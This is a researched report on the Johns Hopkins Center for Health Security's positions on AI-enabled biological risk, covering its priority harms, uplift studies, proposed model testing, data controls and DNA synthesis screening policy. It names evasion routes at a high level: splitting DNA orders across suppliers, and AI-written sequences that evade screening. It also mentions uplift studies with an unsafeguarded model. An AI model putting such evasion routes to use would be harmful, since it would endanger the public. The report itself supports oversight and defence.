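# The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on AI and biosecurity priorities

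## What is the Center, and what did it work on before AI?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a US research group at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health that studies epidemics, biological weapons and the safety of work with dangerous pathogens. Its staff publish research, brief officials and testify before Congress. In 2023 the Center also began regularly advising the US government on artificial intelligence (AI). It calls this work AIxBio, a term for the overlap of AI and biotechnology that covers both the hoped-for benefits and the dangers.

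Many weaknesses in US preparedness have nothing to do with AI. Health departments miss outbreaks, vaccines arrive late, and hospitals have little room for a surge of contagious patients. A recurring question in the Center's recent work is whether attention to AI-enabled bioterrorism draws effort away from fixing these weaknesses or strengthens the case for fixing them. The answer depends partly on what the Center was asking for before it turned to AI.

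### Founding, funders and a foothold in Congress

D.A. Henderson, who had earlier directed the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication program, founded the Center in 1998, according to a brochure from the Center (2019). It was first called the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies, according to the entry *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism website. The Center describes itself in *Our History* as the first organization outside government to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. It held national symposia on bioterrorism, published papers in the medical journal *JAMA* on treating victims of biological agents, and in 2001 ran Dark Winter, an exercise about a fictional smallpox attack on the United States.

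The Center says Dark Winter strongly influenced the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. It also says it helped shape the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, the main US preparedness law, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal agency that pays for late-stage development of emergency vaccines and drugs. These claims are hard to verify from outside, but they show that the Center counts its research as successful when it affects budgets and laws.

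The Center's mission has widened over time. It is now "to protect people's health from epidemics and disasters" and to keep communities resilient, which covers natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks. The Center has long given special weight to the worst cases. It published an early working paper defining global catastrophic biological risks, and in its 20th anniversary year it ran Clade X, an exercise about the political decisions leaders would face in a worldwide biological catastrophe. The Center's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) has a section on the exercise.

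Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, shares that interest in worst cases and also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. It gave the Center $16 million in 2017. In the Center's announcement, *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security*, the director, Tom Inglesby, predicted "a transformative impact on our work". A 2019 grant from Open Philanthropy funded policy research, communications and advocacy, and the Center's fellowship for people starting careers in biosecurity. By May 2022 its grants to the Center totaled more than $40 million, according to the EA Forum. The Center's *Who We Are* page lists many other backers, without amounts, including the World Health Organization, the Gates and Rockefeller foundations, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Departments of Defense and State.

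In October 2020, the Center (2020) launched the Capitol Hill Steering Committee on Pandemic Preparedness and Health Security. Two Democratic and two Republican senators joined as honorary co-chairs, and three former federal health officials joined as founding members. The Center sponsors and manages the group, which is not a committee of Congress. The group educates congressional offices and federal agencies through briefings and technology demonstrations.

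The committee's events give a rough idea of what the Center wanted those offices to hear about. The Center's *The Capitol Hill Steering Committee on Health Security* lists 28 events from the launch to January 2026, most of them about vaccination, testing, masks, stockpiles, hospital capacity and preparedness budgets. One session, in February 2024, was about AI, with speakers from the National Security Council, the Department of Energy and OpenAI. The list is weak evidence for the period in which the Center's AI work grew, because it includes only two events after September 2024.

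### The people

Tom Inglesby, the Center's director, is a physician who trained in infectious diseases and has cared for patients with HIV. According to his Center profile, he chaired the board of scientific counselors for the CDC's preparedness office from 2010 to 2019 and served on a group that examined laboratory safety at federal agencies after a series of accidents. He was the White House's national coordinator for COVID-19 testing in 2021–2022. He also speaks before Congress more often than anyone else at the Center.

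Gigi Kwik Gronvall, an immunologist, is a founding member of the Center. The Center's profile of her lists a book on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their genes, and testimony to Congress on the security of high-containment laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. More recently, she sat on a National Academies committee on the biosecurity risks and benefits of AI in the life sciences, according to CSPO's *Gigi Gronvall*. Anita Cicero, a lawyer, was deputy director for much of the period this report covers and is now senior strategic advisor. According to the Center's profile of her, she chairs a World Health Organization working group on dual-use research, which is research done for good purposes whose results could also cause serious harm.

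Two others came to the subject through emerging technology. Jassi Pannu, an internal medicine physician, worked on AI-enabled diagnostics at Google before joining the Center in 2025, according to the Center's profile of her. She leads its research on AI and biosecurity, including new ways to test the safety of AI models for biology, according to Biohub's page *Jassi Pannu*. Melissa Hopkins, a lawyer and former congressional technology fellow, led the AIxBio project team as senior policy advisor. She has since moved to Tinycode, a startup that builds secure environments for testing AI, and still advises the Center on emerging technology, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *Melissa Hopkins*.

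### What the Center wanted before 2023

In June 2021 the Center sent thirteen proposals to Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate health committee. Burr also co-chaired the steering committee. *Recommendations to Senators Murray and Burr to Improve the Nation's Public Health* drew heavily on the failures of the COVID-19 response, but several of its complaints predated the pandemic. Inglesby had raised some of them with the Senate health committee three years earlier.

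The first proposal dealt with vaccines and medicines. Federal programs mostly developed them against a list of known threats, which left the country exposed to viruses not on the list. The Center asked for a dedicated "Disease X" program, named after the placeholder term for a pathogen not yet known. Scientists would identify the viral families most likely to cause a pandemic and design antiviral compounds against a biological pathway shared by all members of a family. When a new member appeared, developers would adapt those compounds. Congress would pay for this with new money for BARDA and its counterpart in the Department of Defense.

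Inglesby (2018), in *Facing 21st Century Public Health Threats*, told senators that the government had a rehearsed plan for producing a pandemic vaccine in five to six months, but only for influenza. He wanted a national target of six months or less for other major epidemics too, as the president's science advisers had recommended in 2016. The Center's 2021 proposals also addressed how to get a finished vaccine into people. Injections need glass vials and trained staff, and both run short in a mass campaign. The Center wanted federal support for skin patches, tablets and other methods that could immunize a substantial part of the population within days to weeks.

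On outbreak detection, the Center pointed out that the government's epidemic modelers worked in informal agency teams or volunteered from universities. The Biden administration had announced a national forecasting center, and Congress had already provided $500 million for it and for better health data. The Center asked Congress to write the forecasting center into law and fund it every year, so that it would outlast the emergency. It also wanted BARDA to develop more home tests for infectious diseases, regulators to review them faster and insurers to pay for them. It made a smaller request for a public register of antibody surveys, which measure how many people have already had an infection. Researchers in one state often learned of a survey in another only after it had finished.

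The Center asked that the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, buy reusable rubber-like respirators for health workers and essential workers at high risk. The stockpile would repeat the selection every two years, through competition or increasingly strict requirements, to give manufacturers a reason to improve their respirators. It would keep disposable N95 masks for people who could not wear the reusable kind. The Center thought effective respirators could save hundreds of thousands of lives in the next pandemic, but that figure assumed widespread use by the public, a much larger group than the workers the stockpile would supply.

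State and local health departments had a more basic problem with money. Inglesby said in 2018 that the main federal grant for public health emergencies had fallen from $940 million in 2002 to $660 million, and the grant for hospital preparedness from $515 million at its start to $250 million. Budget pressure had cut the public health workforce by tens of thousands in a decade. When Zika arrived, emergency funding took more than 230 days to come through. Inglesby backed a standing emergency fund of $500 million to $1 billion that agencies could draw on immediately, but said it should not replace the yearly grants. In 2021 the Center asked for another stream of grants to pay community health workers and the local and religious groups that employ them, because those groups had reached people whom hospitals and health departments had not.

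Most of the thirteen proposals were about what happens once people start falling ill, and most would be as useful against a natural outbreak as against an attack. None was about AI or about stopping somebody from making a pathogen.

### Dangerous experiments and biological weapons

The Center also worked on prevention, where its views were more contentious. Some scientists alter viruses to learn what would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope these experiments will help them learn which natural strains to watch for and how to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that a laboratory accident or theft could start a pandemic. The Center says it helped drive the debate that led the US government to pause funding for this research and then write a new policy for it.

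The government lifted the pause in December 2017. A month later Inglesby told the Senate that he did not believe the benefits of the work were worth the risks. Since it would now go ahead, he asked the agencies to publish which experiments they had approved or refused and how they had weighed the risks. He also asked them to say whether there were any experiments scientists should never do. He wanted the United States to seek common rules with other countries, but warned against slowing the rest of biology, which he considered almost entirely beneficial. Center faculty returned to the subject in 2022 and early 2023, when federal advisers were reviewing the rules. The Center's *Policy & Legislative Priorities* lists several responses to proposed policies and a commentary in *Science* from that period.

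In his 2018 testimony, Inglesby cited the creation of synthetic horsepox, a close relative of smallpox. Scientists had published an account of the work the week before. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer specifies, so a person may be able to build a virus without obtaining a sample. The safeguard is gene synthesis screening, in which the company checks who the customer is and whether the ordered sequence could be dangerous. By late 2023, Inglesby wanted Congress to require these checks for every purchase of made-to-order DNA in the United States.

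A state with a weapons program has its own laboratories and may not need a commercial supplier, so policy toward states relies more on treaties, intelligence and defense planning. The Center's people took part in this work mainly as advisers. Gronvall served from 2010 to 2020 on a committee that advised the secretary of defense on nuclear, biological and chemical threats. She also presented proposals on governing science at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. The Center also organized unofficial biosecurity talks with experts from the United States, India and Southeast Asia.

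Two kinds of AI system later became relevant to this work. A large language model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, learns mainly from text, and the worry is that it could explain or simplify steps that used to require an expert. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, and can predict or design biological structures. In his November 2023 Senate testimony, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, Inglesby called biological AI models "biological design tools", the Center's earlier term for them, and gave as examples models that design proteins or predict how a pathogen might evade the immune system.

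### Who speaks for the Center

The Center issued its 2021 proposals in its own name, as it does its formal comments to federal agencies, so their contents, including the request for a Disease X program, can fairly be called the Center's position. Testimony and interviews express the individual's own views. Inglesby opened both his 2018 and his 2023 testimony by stating that the opinions were his and did not necessarily reflect the views of Johns Hopkins University. His judgment that some virus experiments are not worth the risk is therefore personal, even though he runs the Center.

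A single document can mix personal and institutional views. In the 2023 testimony, Inglesby recommended most measures as "I", but he said "my Center" had been calling for a gene synthesis screening framework alongside other researchers and companies in the industry. Some of the responses on pathogen research carry the names of Center faculty, so they fall somewhere between personal and institutional opinion. A journal article represents the views of its authors, who often include people from outside the Center. Anything Hopkins has written since leaving the staff is not a Center statement unless the Center also put its name to it.

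## Which AI risks does the Center put first, and how has its assessment changed?

In Senate testimony on November 8, 2023, Inglesby asked Congress to put two biological risks from AI above all others. One is that AI could make it easier or faster to bring back dangerous viruses, such as smallpox, that are extinct or survive only in laboratories. The other is that AI could help someone create an entirely new agent that starts a pandemic.

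Those were his personal views, but the Center adopted them the following month in *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023), a report on a late November meeting of 51 people from AI companies, government and research groups. The Center added pandemics among animals and plants, and included accidents as well as deliberate misuse. It has since repeated the two risks with little change. On its *AIxBio* page, which lists publications up to June 2026, the Center still names both as the minimum that governance should address. Its views have changed more on how close these harms are and which AI models deserve the most attention.

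### Why pandemics come first

The Center ranks biological risks by how bad the outcome could be. A toxin or a non-contagious pathogen can kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a May 2025 paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *PLOS Computational Biology*, argues that a contagious pathogen can keep spreading after the accident or attack that released it. The Center's 2023 meeting report acknowledged that non-contagious weapons capable of mass casualties also deserve attention, but recommended that rules start with pandemics because they might be impossible to stop.

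There is also a practical argument for setting priorities, since nobody can test an AI model for every way it might contribute to a biological accident or crime. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) added that trying to do so would sacrifice too much science and public health preparedness. Many AI companies lacked biosecurity specialists and wanted the government to tell them which threats mattered most. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025) warned the White House that a vague duty to guard against biological risk could push companies into running dozens of expensive tests.

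The third reason Inglesby gave the Senate was that he had seen earlier efforts on biological threats pay too little attention to the worst cases, and he feared the same would happen with AI.

The PLOS paper acknowledges a drawback to this ranking. Traditional biosafety gives more attention to accidents that are less serious but more common, while testers following the Center's approach would get to some of the likelier harms later. Because the ranking leaves out probability, it is a poor guide to how worried to be, though it seems a reasonable way to decide what to test first.

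One of the two priority harms also looks closer than the other. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) said that existing language models make the return of extinct viruses more feasible because the relevant knowledge already exists. They thought new agents were more likely to come from biological AI models.

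### More people, or worse pathogens

That judgment rests on a distinction found in most of the Center's work on AI. The main fear about language models is that they will increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, an effect specialists call "uplift". Biological AI models are mostly research tools for experts and may do little for a novice. The fear there is that they will "raise the ceiling of harm" by helping someone design a pathogen worse than any that exists.

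The ceiling argument depends on the claim that natural selection tends to work against the most lethal strains, because pathogens often do better when their hosts survive. In their 2024 preprint, Pannu and colleagues cited a 2006 National Academies report, which concluded that natural diseases may not show how dangerous an engineered one could be. They said future biological models might let users explore designs that have never occurred in nature, but found it hard to predict concretely how this would happen.

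In 2023 the Center was mostly concerned with language models. The November meeting hardly discussed biological AI models, noting only that they also deserved attention soon. By September 2024 the Center was pressing NIST to include them. In *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it pointed to ESM3, a protein model released that June. ESM3 was trained on data from 2.78 billion proteins, and its largest version has 98 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The developers left out data on viruses for the openly available version, which suggested to the Center that they had considered the risk of misuse.

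The Center acknowledged that it was unclear how much ESM3 or similar models increased the risk of misuse, because nobody had published a study of the question. It wanted NIST to cover these models because of their rapid growth and what they might plausibly do, though it had no evidence that any of them had made an attack easier.

The same comment explains that the Center stopped calling these systems "biological design tools" because some worrying abilities, such as predicting how an epidemic will spread, don't involve design.

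The distinction between language models and specialized biological models is useful but not strict, because a language model can help a non-expert use one of the biological models. This would combine wider access with greater potential harm. Hanke and colleagues thought NIST's draft guidance gave this too little attention and asked NIST to stress the need to test for it.

### The seven capabilities of concern

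The Center tried to specify which AI abilities would matter, because "prevent pandemics" is too broad an instruction for someone testing a model. It calls these abilities "capabilities of concern."

It began with rules for laboratories. US policy on dual-use research already identified seven kinds of result that call for extra oversight. In broad terms, they are making a pathogen:

- more harmful
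- able to defeat immunity
- resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- more stable or easier to spread
- able to infect different hosts
- more dangerous to a particular population
- available again after it has become extinct or been eradicated

For each category, the June 2024 preprint gave examples of what AI might eventually do.

The preprint focuses on capabilities instead of using the more familiar method of listing dangerous pathogens. A list is clear and easy to enforce, and it still works well for controlling access to physical samples. But it cannot include a pathogen nobody has made yet, and it may give regulators a false sense of security.

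That summer the Center brought together specialists in biology, AI and national security, who identified seven AI capabilities as the most worrying. This list overlaps with the seven policy categories but is separate from them. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) took the work to a wider audience in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, a comment in *Nature* by three people from the Center and two from the research organization RAND. They urged governments to decide faster which risks deserved the most attention.

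The Center gave five examples from the experts' list in its comment to the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests AI models (*Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations*, 2024). They concern evading immunity, controlling how a pathogen spreads, adapting animal diseases to people, harming particular populations, and modeling the spread of disease from genetic data. The last is hard to treat only as a risk, because health agencies badly want better models of how diseases spread, and in 2021 the Center itself asked Congress to fund a national forecasting center.

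The May 2025 PLOS paper narrowed the subject to biological AI models and aligned the examples with a 2024 federal policy that gives potential pandemic pathogens the strictest oversight. Pannu and colleagues judged that only one of the AI capabilities listed in the paper, related to immune evasion, had been fully realized and scientifically validated. Developers were working on several others.

The list was largely a forecast, based on expert judgment and on rules written for laboratory experiments. The preprint cautioned that old categories would probably miss some of the risks that arise when people combine several AI systems. The Center still used the list as the basis for its later proposals on testing and data controls.

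### How close is the danger?

The Center's early statements expressed both alarm and considerable uncertainty. Inglesby told the Senate in November 2023 that people could misuse AI to create these threats "now or in the foreseeable future". He described early technical studies that outside researchers had shown him as "quite worrying", but said the risks clearly needed more study. The Center's meeting report that December described the risk as "nascent" and said it was still unclear how much AI would lower the barriers to making biological weapons, but it called for mandatory safety measures anyway.

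About a year later, Inglesby gave more detail in an interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. He said that neither language models nor biological AI models yet seemed able to produce designs for the things he feared most. Asked about a would-be terrorist, he replied that an untrained person suddenly making a dangerous pathogen "isn't my dominant concern today", although it might become possible in the future, because such a person would still need to know how to work in a laboratory.

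He was more worried about people who already have those skills. Hundreds of thousands of scientists around the world have advanced training, and a government with a clandestine weapons program could use AI to make its scientists' work easier. He also said that a state might pass a weapon to an allied armed group, but that he knew of no evidence of this. He was worried about accidents too, because a well-meaning scientist might use AI to predict a dangerous virus and then make it to check the prediction.

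This differs from the usual concern about chatbots, which is that AI will turn amateurs into bioterrorists. If trained scientists in state programs are the greater danger, testing how much a chatbot helps a beginner measures only part of the risk.

In March 2025, Hopkins and colleagues stated the Center's position that the leading AI models did "not yet" have capabilities that could lead to high-consequence biological harm. They expected progress over the next year or two in reasoning, robotics, larger biological models and AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions toward a goal. They wrote that in the "very near future" these advances could lower the expertise needed to make biological weapons and increase the damage such weapons could do.

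The Center emphasized different but compatible risks to different audiences. That comment, sent to the Trump administration as it drafted its AI Action Plan, focused on foreign adversaries and other malicious actors. On the same day, the Center sent NIST the comment by Hanke and colleagues, who expected well-intentioned people to cause a significant share of the harm by accident. They reasoned that the overwhelming majority of people use these models for good purposes, and that laboratory research already has a history of such accidents.

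Five weeks later, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) challenged the "not yet" assessment by describing new research in which leading models did better than human scientists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

By December 2025, the Center was citing such results in its own testimony. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) told a House subcommittee that some language models now outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers basic knowledge, practical know-how and image interpretation. On another test, the best models beat most human experts at tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment, and their code ran successfully in a real laboratory. But a third test, of AI agents in computational biology, suggested that agents needed significant development before they could work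 as fully autonomous colleagues.

Pannu also reported that researchers had used biological AI models to generate complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and had then made working viruses from them. She called this an important proof of concept for AI-based pathogen design. It is important because it shows that AI can design a whole working virus, though not that it can design one that spreads among people. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), designing a transmissible agent with current AI tools is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule.

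Pannu told Congress that current biological models had significant limitations and that AI might play an increasing role in serious biological risks "in the coming years". She did not say that AI had crossed the threshold the Center had set in March. She also said that biological AI models received too little attention compared with language models, nearly the opposite of the Center's own emphasis two years earlier.

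In July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* stated that language models could already give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. This is a stronger claim than Pannu's, but it is still about guidance, and someone who gets good advice from a model may be unable to carry it out.

That month, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, examined the use of biological tools by AI agents in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The experts it consulted saw two kinds of risk. Agents could choose, explain or even operate tools that used to require expertise, and they could help sophisticated users develop more advanced threats. The Center already had both concerns, but now a single system could contribute to both. The Center had anticipated this in 2023, when it noted that language models were beginning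 to work with specialized models and robotic equipment. The Forum called its findings preliminary. They came from conversations with experts, so they are better evidence of what specialists expect than of what agents have done.

### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

Critics of these warnings point out that even with an AI model's answer, somebody still has to obtain materials, work with living organisms, test the result and find a way to release it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, emphasizes these steps between a design and a weapon. It found many existing studies speculative or limited in method, and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk.

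Early experiments gave the critics some support. In two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024, people played attackers planning a biological attack, some with access to a leading language model and others with only ordinary internet search. Access to a model did not improve the plans by a statistically significant amount, even in the study that used a model without its usual safeguards.

The Center's researchers accept much of this. In the 2024 preprint, Pannu and colleagues reported both results and added that an attacker with a competent plan would still need equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing the work. They replied first that the studies were small and used models from mid-2023. They also noted that in one of the studies, experts with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored higher on all five measures. None of those differences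 was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with newer models and more people.

The Center also replies that the barrier is getting lower. As early as 2023, it worried that language models would supply tacit knowledge and troubleshooting as well as facts, and the virology results Pannu cited two years later fit that prediction well. Cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines do much of the work, are a second way around the barrier. In late 2024, Inglesby said these laboratories could not yet produce viruses, but he thought they would eventually be able to.

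A high score on a virology test shows that a model can answer difficult practical questions, but not that a beginner with its help can do the work at the bench. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* is more cautious, saying that recent assessments place models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Using such results to estimate the actual danger is harder still. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempted this for epidemics started by lone attackers, with estimates from six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records, but stressed that such estimates need better underlying evidence.

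Inglesby's point about trained scientists may be the best answer to the critics, because it holds even if AI cannot teach anyone laboratory skills. A state program already has skilled staff, equipment and an organization, so AI would help it by saving time or suggesting designs that its scientists would not have found. The early studies could not show how large that advantage is, because they tested how general-purpose language models help with planning. None examined models trained on biological data or combinations of AI tools.

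In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues wrote that no independent group had yet published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. In December, Pannu told Congress that developers were still releasing more capable biological models, often without basic safety assessments.

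## What has the Center asked governments and AI developers to do?

In November 2023, Inglesby wanted Congress to require safety testing of AI models with serious potential for biological misuse. By December 2025, Pannu was making a narrower request, that a federal body have the authority to decide which few biological models need testing and the money to work out how to test them. Both also wanted a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

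Between the two hearings, in March 2025, the Center sent the White House four recommendations for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy.

### What stayed and what moved

The table groups the requests by subject. In 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Subject | November 2023 (three requests) | March 2025 (four requests) | December 2025 (five requests) |
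| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA orders | Require every US buyer to use suppliers that screen | Keep the 2024 federal screening framework | Pass a law on gene synthesis |
| AI testing | Require developers to test their models and have an agency audit them | Have the AI Safety Institute develop tests, leading to standards | Let CAISI define which biological models pose risks to society; fund it to track language models, agents and robotics |
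| Other | Review whether the president's AI order covers the worst biological risks | Invest in data and computing; train people in both AI and biology | Control access to dangerous biological data; update laboratory safety rules for AI-generated designs |

Inglesby's requests built on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed nine days earlier. As Inglesby read it, the order required companies to report the results of any safety tests on their most powerful models but did not require them to run any. He wanted a law requiring companies, universities and other groups to test such models before release, because nobody can recall a model once it is freely available online. An agency would audit the developers' tests and could run its own. It would also tell Congress what powers it needed when a model failed, such as the power to pause or end the model's development.

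The March 2025 comment contains no such mandate. Hopkins and colleagues advised against "excessive regulations that attempt to eliminate all potential risks". They asked the AI Safety Institute to develop reliable tests first and then standards, and suggested that it certify independent companies to do the testing. They argued, largely on commercial grounds, that outside testing would increase trust in American AI and create a new industry, as they said strict standards had done in pharmaceuticals and medical devices.

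In December, Pannu moved partway back toward binding rules. She wanted CAISI to develop ways of evaluating biological models before development and before release, and to link the results to safety standards. She said developers might need to be required to keep a future model's code and weights (its learned parameters) private if it could design working viruses of many kinds. She pointed out that no federal law required AI companies to report their safety results, but her five requests did not include a general duty to test.

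The change of administration explains only part of this. The Center's focus on a few extreme risks began under Biden, with Inglesby's two priorities in 2023 and the expert meeting on capabilities of concern in the summer of 2024. The missing mandate and the March comment's talk of American dominance fit the change better. The audience may also have mattered, since the White House cannot pass laws, but Pannu was addressing Congress, which can. She also gave a practical reason for caution. Researchers had no shared understanding of which biological capabilities were dangerous or how to test for them, which made it hard to require testing.

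### Choosing which models to test

The Center has proposed a standard set of tests that developers or outside testers could run on many different models. The first tests would cover capabilities that could lead to a national or global mass-casualty event. The Center's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes three steps for CAISI: rank the outcomes it most wants to prevent, identify the AI capabilities that could lead to them, and write tests for those capabilities.

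Tests for language models often consist of questions, which won't work for a biological model that produces genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Hopkins researchers and their colleagues suggested adapting some of the tests developers already use to measure how well their biological models perform. Other tests would have to be new, because developers have little scientific reason to measure, for example, whether a model can write sequences that escape DNA screening.

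Hopkins expected very few biological models to need CAISI's attention. Her example was Evo 2, released in February 2025, which she described as the largest biological model at the time. It has 40 billion parameters and took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train. She called it twice the size of the protein model ESM3, presumably in terms of training computation, because the largest ESM3 has more parameters than Evo 2.

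Computing power and parameter count can rank the same models differently, and neither measures what a model has learned about pathogens. Hopkins noted that these models are smaller than the leading language models but may have more worrying biological abilities because of their training data. She wanted CAISI to consider that data along with computing power and parameters, as well as how general a model is, how well it works with other models and how far it can act by itself. CAISI would then offer to test the selected models under voluntary agreements. The Center has some experience of this work, since Pannu provided the safety evaluation for Evo 2.

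The Center also wanted CAISI to give developers guidance on protecting model weights from hackers and dishonest employees. The Center favored export controls on the weights of a narrow class of biological models with pandemic potential.

### Controls on data, laboratories and DNA

Pannu and her colleagues drafted five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered BDL-0 to BDL-4. Each higher level covers data with more risk relative to its benefit and adds stricter controls. Most biological data would be unaffected. The strictest levels are for data such as comprehensive datasets linking genetic changes in a pandemic pathogen to changes in its behavior. Approved researchers would use such data inside a secure computing environment. Some developers already leave data on viruses and toxins out of their training sets, but no government-backed panel has told them which data matter. Pannu therefore wanted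 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to create an official framework.

Pannu's proposal on laboratory safety addresses a gap in the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines. The guidelines are based on the assumption that a scientist has chosen each genetic change, which lets reviewers judge the risk of the work. But an AI model can produce a design with changes that no person chose. Pannu wanted the NIH to specify when a human biosafety expert must review such a design and how to decide on the precautions for making it.

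DNA screening is the last check before a digital design becomes physical material. A customer can try to evade it by splitting an order for a dangerous sequence among several companies, so that none of them sees the whole sequence. The Center proposed that NIST designate a third party to run a database for reports of possible split orders. Suppliers could not use it to see their competitors' orders. The Center thought the database would probably need money from Congress.

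Hopkins wanted cloud laboratories to run similar customer checks, log users and experiments, and have some way to verify the samples people send in. She wrote that these rules should be in place before the government builds a national network of such laboratories.

### One model, from training data to DNA order

Suppose all of the Center's proposals are in force, and a university group builds a model to design harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The same abilities might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

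A group that wants a restricted dataset on a pandemic virus must first request it, show who its members are and why they need the data, and work in a secure environment. These requirements stop anonymous users from downloading the data to train their own models. They don't restrict data that is already public, and a well-equipped laboratory could generate new data itself.

CAISI then offers to test the finished model, because the model is fairly general and was trained on sensitive viral data. If the tests reveal a capability of concern, the group can keep the weights private and give access only to vetted users. But the group could decline the offer. If it publishes the weights, someone else can retrain the model on other data, and the original test results may no longer apply.

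Next, a scientist with approved access asks the model for a design and plans to make it. A biosafety expert reviews the design and can require stronger containment or advise against the work. This review is the best chance to prevent an accident by a well-meaning researcher. The expert may still misjudge a virus that has never existed, and a person planning an attack would avoid the review.

If someone with a stolen copy of an AI model orders DNA, a supplier can refuse because the customer has no credible laboratory or because the order matches a known threat. But a new AI-generated sequence may not match any known threat, and Pannu told Congress that developers and outside researchers had reported models able to write sequences that evade screening software.

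The customer check is also weak against a trained scientist employed at a legitimate institution, and a state weapons program may be able to make its own DNA. Inglesby said he worried most about such scientists and state programs. Stopping them depends largely on the earlier controls on data and models, which are the least developed part of the Center's program.

### What happened to the proposals

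DNA screening has advanced furthest, though slowly. In April 2024, under Biden's order, the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. It required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they met its standards. The first stage, due in April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A second stage, due in October 2026, would have lowered the minimum length to 50 nucleotides and added ways to detect short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous.

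President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before either stage began. This made Inglesby's proposed review of the order moot and left suppliers unsure whether the framework still applied. The Center runs a website that helps companies comply, and Hopkins and colleagues reported receiving many questions about this. They asked the administration to reaffirm the framework and postpone its deadline by a couple of months.

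In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for a legislative proposal to cover buyers without federal funding. Under the Action Plan, published that July, enforcement would replace the suppliers' own declarations. The plan also called for a way to share data about suspicious customers and gave CAISI the lead in evaluating advanced AI systems for national security risks.

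Hopkins noted that several of these measures matched the Center's main recommendations. This is only modest evidence that the Center influenced them, because the May order had already committed the government to stronger screening and other groups also wanted it.

The 90 days passed without the new rules, and in December Pannu suggested that the House subcommittee call for their release. The White House issued them on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

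The new policy is much stricter than the 2024 framework. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

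It still applies only to recipients of federal money, and by one estimate, 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, described other gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, said that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers. Gronvall was concerned about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. She also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch.

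Only Congress can extend screening to everyone, which Inglesby asked for in 2023. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), a paper from the Center, describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

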